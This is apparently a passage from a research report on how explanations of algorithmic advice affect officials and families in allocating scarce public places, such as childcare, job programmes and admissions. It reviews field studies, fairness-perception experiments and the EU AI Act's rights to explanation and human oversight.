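The charts in the parole experiment used the share of the AI's positive predictions that were correct. If an authority applied this measure to awards of points, its chart would show no bias, even though the software refuses twice as many qualified newcomers. If it applied the measure to refusals, the chart would show a gap of 25 percentage points. Officers who saw only the first chart would have a very different idea of which advice to doubt from officers who saw only the second.

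### Priority criteria that go with origin or income

The unequal treatment described so far comes from mistakes or prejudice, but the rules can also cause it. Sofia's points for long residence put newcomers at a disadvantage, whatever their nationality. Bunkyo's point for families without grandparents nearby probably helps newcomers.

For an additive score, an authority can calculate how much each criterion contributes to the average difference between two groups:

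contribution = points × difference between the groups' shares

Suppose a town uses both criteria. Among families from abroad, 60% arrived within the past year and 80% have no grandparents nearby. Among other families, the figures are 10% and 40%. For simplicity, families who arrived within the past year get 3 points for residence, and all others get the full 8. On average, families from abroad then get 2.5 fewer points than other families under the residence rule (5 × 0.5) and 0.4 more under the grandparents rule (1 × 0.4), which leaves them 2.1 points behind. Removing nationality from the files would not change either difference.

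A rule trace would show the residence rule correctly, so an officer who thinks the rule is unfair has no error to fix. If she still adds 5 points for the newcomers whose files she handles, they gain an advantage over newcomers whose files went to a colleague, one of whom may lose a place as a result. Whoever sets the points table should decide whether long residence counts. The average difference in points doesn't show how many places the rule moves from one group to another, but trial runs of the matching would, as they did for Koriyama's sibling bonuses.

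Working hours may be related to income in a similar way. A parent with several small jobs may work as many hours as a parent with one full-time job but have more certificates that the software could misread. A rule trace can help the officer catch those errors.

But even with faithful explanations and unbiased software, the officer can treat families unequally by checking some groups more than others. Suppose the software credits five families from abroad and five other families with too many hours, and the officer opens the certificates of 80% of the families from abroad but 20% of the others. On average, she finds four of the five errors among families from abroad and one of the five among the rest. Every correction is right, but four of the other families keep points they shouldn't have, compared with one family from abroad. An authority can prevent this by choosing at random which certificates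 she opens.

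## What professionals do with advice in real allocation systems

Professionals who allocate real places and services often depart from AI advice, and some ignore it. It is unclear whether this means the over-reliance seen in online experiments disappears at work, because most field studies compare one piece of advice with another, or advice with no advice, and so can't isolate the effect of explanations. Apart from the MIT Solve experiment, only the first study in this table varied the explanation itself.

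| Setting | What was scarce | Who decided, and what they saw | What the researchers randomised | Did the explanation vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job centres in a European country | Help for people at risk of long-term unemployment | Counsellors, a risk rating | Which centres showed reasons for the rating | Yes |
| Selective US university | Places for about 5% of applicants | Admissions officers, a score from 1 to 10 | Which of two models supplied the score | No |
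| Child protection in Colorado | Investigations | Teams of social workers, a score from 1 to 20 | Whether the team could see the score | No |
| Georgia State University | Advisers' time | Student advisers, risk alerts | The whole advising programme | Not separately |
| Pilot in employment offices | Places in labour market programmes | Caseworkers, a statistical support system | Which caseworkers used the system | Not separately |
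| Swedish employment service | Places in a support programme | Caseworkers, a recommendation and ten ranked factors | Nothing | No |
| Rotterdam | Investigators' time | Officials, a ranked list | Nothing | No |

### Reasons that match what a counsellor already believes

Counsellors at the public employment agency in the first row rate each new jobseeker's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, gave counsellors at six job centres a rating from a model with 95 inputs. At three of the centres, the screen also showed the six facts that a feature attribution method had ranked highest. The counsellors then kept or replaced the model's rating and scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5.

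The researchers expected counsellors to feel surer when the listed facts matched their own ideas about unemployment. Nobody had asked the counsellors for these ideas, so the researchers inferred them from the final ratings. A regression picked out seven facts that best accounted for those ratings, including age, receipt of a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. For each jobseeker, the researchers counted how many of the seven were among the model's top six, and then calculated

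effect = (A − B, explanation shown) − (A − B, explanation not shown)

where A is the average confidence when at least four facts matched and B is the average when few or none did. The effect was 0.28 points when they compared four or more matches with none, 0.08 when they compared them with at most one, and 0.03 when they compared them with at most two.

The explanations did not make counsellors more confident in general. When few facts matched, the explanation lowered confidence in the regressions where its effect was significant. Explanations could also make counsellors more confident in setting a risk rating above the model's, if the facts listed were ones that usually led them to do so, such as a ninth-grade education or citizenship of a country outside the EU.

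The design of the screen may have contributed. For a high-risk rating, it listed only facts that raised the risk, and for a low-risk rating, only facts that lowered it. A counsellor could therefore see six reasons for a rating and none against it, even if some facts in the model counted against it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers tested significance by reshuffling individual assessments, but they had assigned the explanations to whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so reshuffling the centres could not have given a p-value below 0.05. Wan and colleagues argue that differences between the centres are unlikely to account for an effect that grows with the number of matches. But the same pattern could appear if, for instance, counsellors at the three centres with explanations were surer about older jobseekers.

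The experiment doesn't establish whether explanations led to better ratings or to more acceptance of wrong ones. It also measured confidence, which could affect an allocation. If two jobseekers have the same high risk rating and one training place is left, a counsellor may give it to the person whose rating she feels surer about. In childcare, an officer who believes single parents have the greatest need might feel surer about a need score if the list of reasons starts with "single parent" than if it starts with an equally influential fact.

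### Two scores for the same applicant

At a selective US university, a model trained on past admissions decisions estimated each applicant's chance of admission, and officers saw the result as a score from 1 to 10. The score was meant to help them decide which applications to read first and which ones they might be overlooking. The system did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two such models for the 2022 admissions cycle, one on data from a single earlier year and the other on data from two. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, so the researchers could vary the advice without knowingly giving anyone a worse model's score.

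Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were largely independent of which score officers saw.

The average effect was small in percentage points. But so few applicants were admitted that the data are also compatible with an effect of 1.1 points, which would mean over a quarter more admissions for applicants with the higher score. And in 45% of the disagreements, the scores differed by only one step, a difference that a sensible officer might disregard.

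The paper also reports the effect for each size of disagreement, but appears to reverse the signs wherever the first model gave the higher score. The admission rates printed beside those effects give a different picture once both directions are combined:

| Difference between the scores | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
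| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 |
| 5 or 6 | 626 | 0.9% | 3.8% | −2.9 |

When the scores differed by two steps or more, the university admitted about 4.2% of applicants with the higher score and 3.1% of those with the lower. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so officers may have responded to the score when the difference was large enough. However, the effect reversed for the largest differences, the comparison was unplanned, and the paper reports no positive average effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The experiment makes a large average effect unlikely, but it doesn't establish that officers ignored the score.

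Even if the true effect is zero, officers might be giving the score little weight, or they might be using it but discounting modest differences. Either would protect an applicant from an arbitrary choice of model, but an officer who gives the score little weight also gains little from it when it is right. The study does not assess which decisions were right, because selective admissions have no agreed correct answer.

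### A score that helped teams who did not follow it

In the Colorado county studied in *Better Together?*, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30% of them. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could look up a score estimating each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The workers knew what kinds of data the score used but saw no explanation of any individual child's score.

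The trial covered 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance but not the way they combined them, so this evidence is promising but not conclusive.

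With the tool, the teams chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators, who did not see the scores, reported existing injuries in about 11% of the children they were sent to, compared with 6% without the tool. Children the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer serious hospital visits afterwards.

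Notes from the meetings suggest how this could happen. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words that distinguished a new problem from an old one. The score summarised family history that workers would otherwise have had to piece together from records, which may have left them more time to consider the latest report. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

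A study that only counted how often teams followed the score would probably have concluded that the tool had no effect. The usual measures of reliance are based on the assumption that advice works by moving people towards the recommended answer, but here a useful score apparently prompted people to look at something else.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the agency had followed the algorithm more closely. In the first simulation, it investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The researchers used children from the group without the tool, whose outcomes they knew, and divided them into four groups:

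- If the team and the algorithm agreed to investigate, the outcome stayed the same.
- If they agreed not to investigate, it also stayed the same.
- If only the team had investigated, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm.
- If only the algorithm would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm the child had suffered, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

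Even on these generous terms, teams with the score did only slightly better than the algorithm alone for plausible benefits, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than this result supports. The algorithm also didn't use the report that had prompted the meeting, and a system that could read it might have done better.

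The second simulation tested whether a rule requiring investigations at high scores would have helped. Among uninvestigated children with the top score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above when they could. Teams that saw the score had therefore already achieved most of what such a rule might add. In the third simulation, relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, with or without the tool.

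None of this shows whether giving reasons for each score would have helped or harmed. Wan and colleagues recommend teaching professionals how a model works in general and where it falls short, instead of relying on causal-sounding reasons for each case. The Colorado workers had roughly this kind of training, but because every team had it, the trial can't show how much it contributed.

### What professionals know and must do

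Unlike crowd workers, who usually see the same facts the software uses, professionals often have additional information that gives them a good reason to depart from its advice.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for this kind of knowledge in a trial at Georgia State University. Of 1,037 students, 520 got intensive support from specially trained advisers, who held 5,269 meetings with them and could see software alerts about students at risk. After four years, these students' grades were on average 0.16 points higher than those of students with ordinary advising, and they had six more credits. After six years, more of them had graduated. Georgia State was the only one of eleven universities in the wider trial with significant benefits.

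The trial randomised the whole programme, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the advisers. The researchers instead examined the advisers' records of 20 kinds of action, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. For each kind, they tested whether students who received it had different later results from students who looked the same in the university's data. Results differed for five kinds, and from this the researchers estimate that advisers had plausibly used information outside that data to target two in three of their actions.

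The word "plausibly" is needed because career counselling could pass the test even if advisers had assigned it by lottery. If it helped every student equally, its recipients would still do better. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing is necessary but not sufficient. They also lacked the historical risk predictions, so they couldn't check when advisers had departed from an alert. But the advisers' comments support the estimate, since many of them mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that an algorithm would not have had data on.

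A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, described by Lee and colleagues, provides better evidence that professionals can recognise wrong advice. Child welfare workers who screened calls followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Professionals also have legal duties that can decide a case regardless of the score. In Colorado, a team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. If the allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, the team shouldn't investigate, however high the score. A worker who knows this has less reason to rely on the score alone, and she may have to defend the decision if a child comes to harm.

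Routines can also limit reliance. The Colorado teams read out the full report before they looked at the score, and discussed each case until everyone agreed. Admissions officers at the US university also read essays and recommendation letters. Online participants who see a row of data and a prediction don't have letters to read or colleagues who might object.

These are reasonable explanations for low reliance among professionals, but the field studies didn't test them separately. Professionals and crowd workers differed in their tasks, stakes and the advice they saw, as well as their expertise. When the MIT Solve experiment gave experts and other screeners the same task, narratives had similar effects on both. An authority therefore shouldn't assume that its staff will resist persuasive explanations because they are professionals.

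### When it is costly to depart from the advice

The office's rules may influence reliance more than the explanation does. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* reports a pilot in which a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in several employment offices were given a statistical system to help them assign jobseekers to programmes. These caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the system. The evaluation concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to comply.

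Sweden gave its caseworkers much less freedom. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines the system that the public employment service launched in 2020 for its Prepare and Match programme, which offers training or guidance from a provider. A neural network uses 26 kinds of information about the jobseeker, along with data on the local area, to estimate the chance of finding a job within six months. A second step combines this chance with the length of unemployment to classify the person as too near to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away.

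The caseworker sees the recommendation and ten factors ranked by importance. The agency instructs her primarily to follow the recommendation. To overrule a refusal, she has to contact a special working group, which rarely grants exceptions. Some caseworkers told evaluators that they were reluctant to try.

Suppose a caseworker is certain that a refusal is wrong, and considers the mistake as bad as 50 minutes of lost work. If the group grants one request in five, a request is worth 10 minutes to her:

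0.2 × 50 = 10

The professional already knows that the recommendation is wrong, so no explanation will get her to make a request that takes 20 minutes. Accepting the recommendation may be a reasonable response to the agency's procedure, even though it looks like over-reliance from outside. Quicker requests, or a review group that granted more of the good ones, would help more than a better list of factors.

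Some caseworkers said they couldn't tell from the list what had decided a case. Apart from the length of unemployment, the listed factors relate to the estimated chance of a job, but the recommendation also depends on thresholds that the agency adjusts to suit its budget and the number of places. If the agency raised a threshold, a person who qualified on Monday could be refused on Tuesday with the same ten factors on the screen, and the caseworker might search the file for a reason it doesn't contain.

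The main factors listed for a decision can also include one that counted against it. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40% chance of a job, so the system classifies him as too near to the job market. His age lowered that chance, yet it could be listed as a main factor behind the decision.

The Swedish case doesn't show how much the factors affected reliance, because every caseworker saw them and had the same instructions. It also doesn't show whether caseworkers should have departed from the advice more often. A project described in IFAU's *Prediction versus discretion* studies the second question by using the random assignment of jobseekers to caseworkers, some of whom depart from recommendations more readily than others. It estimates how this discretion affects who enters a programme and who later finds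 work. The data include caseworkers' stated reasons for departing from recommendations, but not a comparison between people who saw explanations and people who didn't.

A heavy workload could discourage officers from departing from the advice, much as the Swedish working group did, because each departure takes time they may not have. None of these field studies varied the workload, but the Colorado teams had only minutes per case and still didn't simply follow the score, so time pressure alone doesn't seem to be enough to make professionals follow advice.

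### Hazards in Rotterdam that explanations cannot reach

In each of these cases, an official had an individual decision to make. Some of the dangers in how Rotterdam selected benefit recipients for investigation arose before or after such a decision. Buszydlik and colleagues identified their five types of hazard with a method from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures to control a whole process. They mapped who was supposed to control what and looked for controls that were missing, unsafe or badly timed.

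| Hazard | How it could arise in Rotterdam | Could an ideal explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model used subjective or unsuitable facts and a biased selection of past cases | Hardly, though it might make managers question the data |
| Misinterpreted results | Officials could not see why the model had selected someone | Yes, partly |
| Secrecy about the selection | The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them | No |
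| Late complaints | People who depended on the benefit might be afraid to complain, or not know how to challenge a model | Yes, partly |
| Failure to learn from cleared cases | The model could select people again after an investigation had found nothing wrong | No |

Even the two hazards that explanations could address would have been hard to reduce. The model used 315 facts, which form 49,455 pairs, so an official could check only a small share of the pairs for combined effects. The bias that journalists found against single mothers involved about five facts at once. Some of the counterfactual explanations that the researchers generated for the model changed as many as 70 facts, which is too many to help a person who wants to know what to do differently.

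Explanations might be more practical for complaints if they covered only things that recipients could influence, such as attending appointments. They might also encourage people to object, but recipients would still need a person to help them understand the decision and use their rights.

Repeated investigations show most clearly why a true explanation may not be enough. If the facts about a person stay much the same, the model will tend to select her for investigation again, and the explanation will be as accurate as before. But it will leave out that investigators have already looked into her case and found nothing. The city could have set a stricter threshold for people it had recently cleared, but Buszydlik and colleagues consider an administrative rule simpler and easier to account for.

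Their analysis relies on public documents, and they did not observe officials using explanations, so it can't show how often each hazard caused harm. "Two of five" therefore doesn't mean 40% of the danger. The assumption of ideal explanations does make the negative findings more convincing, because the explanations officials get in practice are unlikely to do better.

A childcare authority could create the same hazard if it used software to choose which families must prove their working hours. A mother with three small jobs might get the request every year because her certificates look unusual, and each time the officer would read a correct explanation of why the software had chosen her. The authority could spare her the next request by noting in her file that last year's check found no error, and by exempting such families for a time unless their circumstances change.

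## What families are told, and what the law requires

An admissions officer needs an explanation before she decides, to judge whether the advice is right, while a family needs one afterwards, to understand the result and see whether there is anything to contest. The same text rarely serves both purposes. Parents can check the line "second parent, part time, 6 points" from memory, while the officer has to find the certificate. But parents usually can't find out how many places there were or who else applied, as the officer can.

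### Appeals as a second check

An appeal can catch an error that the officer accepted. Parents are more likely to notice one because they know, for example, that one of them moved to full-time work in October, even if the new certificate never reached the file. They also have more reason to look, since they could lose the place, while a missed error has little effect on the officer. Whoever hears the appeal also has a specific complaint to check in a single file, while the officer has to read several hundred files without a complaint to guide the search.

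Families appeal only errors that hurt them. Suppose 20 children have wrong scores, ten too low and ten too high. If nine of the ten families whose scores are too low notice the error, and a third of those appeal, appeals will reveal three of the 20 errors. Families whose scores are too high have no reason to complain, and the children they displace may have correct scores.

Ben is such a child, having lost his place because Cem was wrongly awarded 3 hardship points. His parents need to know his score of 26, the cut-off at each nursery on their list, and the criteria that got other children over it. If they learn that the cut-off was 27 and that some children got in with hardship points, they can at least ask the authority to review those awards.

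They can't do the review themselves, because Cem's family is entitled to keep a parent's illness private. A second official could do it for them, by rereading the letters of admitted children who would fall below Ben's score without their hardship points. Here that means one letter, Cem's, since 27 − 3 = 24. (If the chain of displacements began at a nursery that Ben's parents never listed, the official would have to correct the scores there and run the matching again.)

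Without such information, a family may be unable to make a case. *AI under supervision*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, points out that people can hardly challenge an opaque automated decision legally if they can't prove it was unlawful.

### Reasons that make a refusal seem fairer

Much of the research on explaining decisions to the public measures whether people accept the decisions. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant read about decisions on three requests: an asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's application for bilingual daycare for her three-year-old, and a student's application for a master's programme.

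Some participants saw letters signed by a person, and others read that the decision was fully automated. Each letter also gave one of four kinds of reasons, or none. The daycare letter was always a rejection. Participants rated how fair the decision and the applicant's treatment were on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

 Counting the letter without reasons, there were five versions in all:

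| Reason given for refusing the daycare place | Change in fairness rating | Advantage of human over automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 |
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.34 | 0.81 |
| General criteria, such as capacity and closeness to home | +0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria, and that centres further away could have led to an offer | +1.06 | 0.36 |
| Criteria, and that the chosen centres had no free place | +1.46 | 0.26 |

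Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings most, and across the three decisions they helped automated decisions more than human ones. With these reasons, ratings of automated and human decisions did not differ significantly for the asylum seeker and the student. For daycare, a smaller difference remained. Daycare was also the only case in which people clearly preferred the actual cause to the counterfactual, perhaps because the counterfactual seemed to blame the mother for not searching a wider area.

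The best-rated letter would be of little use to Ben's parents. They would learn that the nurseries they chose had no free place, but nothing about the cut-off or why another child got in. Even mentioning "applicable regulations", which gives a reader nothing to check, raised the rating by a third of a point. An authority that chose its letters by how fair they seemed could therefore choose one that hides its mistakes. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because the participants had no mistakes to find.

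Other studies of acceptance found similar results. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made rejections seem fairer to people in the role of job applicants, whether an AI or a human had decided. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026), a survey experiment in France, Germany and Italy, found that explanations made people slightly more willing to delegate decisions to algorithms.

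### Reasons that help people spot a mistake

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran a trial to test whether people could find mistakes in credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine they were applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions. Participants saw the applicant's true details and earned money for each right answer.

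Two of the five decisions were correct. In another, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the other two, it had the right facts but used them badly. It rejected one applicant because of debt collection accounts alone, despite an income of £180,000, and another without considering an income of £280,000.

The first column of figures shows how people did when they saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. The other columns show the difference from the first, in percentage points, for three other explanations. One gave only the facts the algorithm had used and how much each mattered, the next added averages and sources, and the last also added the exact decision rule.

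| | All available data | Facts used | With averages and sources | With the rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong fact | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the neglect of relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

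People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident but made worse judgments. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its logic and stopped asking whether the logic was sound.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Everyone could see the high income in the applicant's details, but only the list of all available data repeated it next to the average for past applicants. According to the letters reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), people who got this list also read that the algorithm did not always consider everything on it, which is close to a hint. Adding the exact rule lowered the share who challenged the reliance on one fact from 71% to 59%. This harm is harder to attribute to other differences, because the two groups otherwise saw the same information.

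The trial had no group without an explanation, and it tested each kind of error with just one case. Still, the result is encouraging for the facts in a childcare admissions decision that parents can most easily check. A parent whose letter credits them with 124 hours a month instead of 142 is in much the same position as the participants who saw the wrong debt record, and over 90% of those participants challenged it. The result is less encouraging for a predicted need score, because the model may produce a wrong score from correct facts.

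The credit letters also invited applicants to challenge the decision, but only with "a valid, appropriate reason". Ben's parents would have trouble finding one if they knew only his score.

### School letters generated from decision records

More than a million parents apply for school places in the UK each year. The usual decision letter names a school but gives little information about why the child got it, so disappointed parents phone the local education authority. For *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues worked with one such authority on letters that explain each child's result.

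In their method, the admissions software records the data, steps and people involved in each decision. Another program picks out the relevant entries and turns them into sentences that the designers planned in advance. The researchers avoided generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading. They report that each sentence can take as little as two hours to develop. In PLEAD's online demonstration, *School Admission Scenario*, visitors can submit an invented application for up to three schools and read the explanation of the result.

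This approach suits nursery places, since the record can include the ranking and the number of places as well as the child's own score. A letter to Ben's parents could give the cut-off without anyone writing it by hand. But if the record contains the wrong working hours, so will the letter. Huynh and colleagues describe the engineering but don't test the letters on parents. If an authority introduced the letters and got fewer calls, it would still need to find out whether parents were spotting errors or had just stopped asking.

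### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* quotes the article, which applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

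The right to an explanation under Article 86 matters most where an official makes the final decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the article applies only where the EU's data protection law doesn't already give such a right, and the relevant part of that law mainly covers fully automated decisions.

The wording of Article 86 doesn't make clear how much it would help Ben. If a language model recommended Cem's hardship points, the authority used AI on his file but not on Ben's. The authority could then argue that it didn't base Ben's refusal on the model's output, even though he would have had a place without it. Ben's parents could reply that the cut-off was a main element of the decision and that the model's advice had raised it.

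The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was also delayed. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its original date as 2 August 2026, and the article is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems. If its date did not change, families may already have the right, but suppliers have more than a year before they must meet the duties that would make good explanations easier to produce.

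### Whether childcare software counts as high-risk AI

Annex III covers systems that decide admission to educational institutions at all levels, and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services, but it does not mention childcare by name. A nursery that national law treats as the first stage of education probably falls under the education entry. One that operates as a social service may fall under the benefits and services entry, but that is more open to dispute.

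The software must also be AI in the legal sense. Under the definition that appears in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but it accepts that some logic-based methods involve inference. For a town in the EU, this suggests the following:

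| Software | AI under the Act? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that adds up published points | Probably not | No, if it isn't AI |
| Matching by a fixed procedure, as in Bunkyo | Probably not | No, if it isn't AI |
| Matching by constraint programming, as in Koriyama | Arguable | Probably, if it is AI |
| Language model that reads hours from certificates | Yes | Perhaps not, if it does only a narrow preparatory task |
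| Language model that recommends hardship points | Yes | Probably |
| Model that predicts a child's need for support | Yes | Probably |

A supplier isn't exempt from the Act just because it never trained a model. The amended Article 10, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems developed without model training, so such systems can fall under the Act.

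Families' rights may therefore depend on how the town wrote its software. If an ordinary program adds up the points, Article 86 of the AI Act probably gives parents no right to an explanation, even though such simple systems are the easiest to explain. Parents then have to rely on national law, and Henning and Langenbach note that German administrative law allows exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated.

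### Human oversight and large errors

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the officials who use them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Omnibus postponed these duties but did not amend the article. It also rewrote the Act's rule on staff training, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

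Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) observe that regulators increasingly favour human oversight, although there is little evidence on how it works in real conditions. An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gives reason to doubt such oversight. In it, 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how 20 American pupils had done in a maths test. For each pupil, they received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. Some participants had to submit it unchanged, and others could adjust it.

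The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles when people could adjust the recommendation and 17.4 when they couldn't. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate recommendations, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and when they made an adjustment, they changed the least accurate ones by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake". Participants who could make adjustments were nevertheless more confident in their predictions.

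(Sele and Chugunova's summary for Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports that people were less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations than a human's. In the paper, they adjusted both about equally often, but changed the algorithm's by less.)

The result is a reason not to assume that a human monitor will catch the worst errors, but it is weaker evidence that people are careless. The monitors saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model had used, and no reasons for its prediction. A large error often meant that a pupil had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, which the monitors could not have seen. Everyone also judged the same 20 pupils in the same order, so only about five pupils account for the large errors, and a few misleading profiles could have produced the difference.

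Whether oversight can work therefore depends on what the officer can check. With a certificate next to the advice, she can see that the software misread the hours, whatever the size of the error. But she can't look up a child's future need to check a predicted need score, which leaves her in the same position as the monitors in Switzerland. Parents who appeal may add new evidence, such as a specialist's report, but they can't look up how much support their child will need either.
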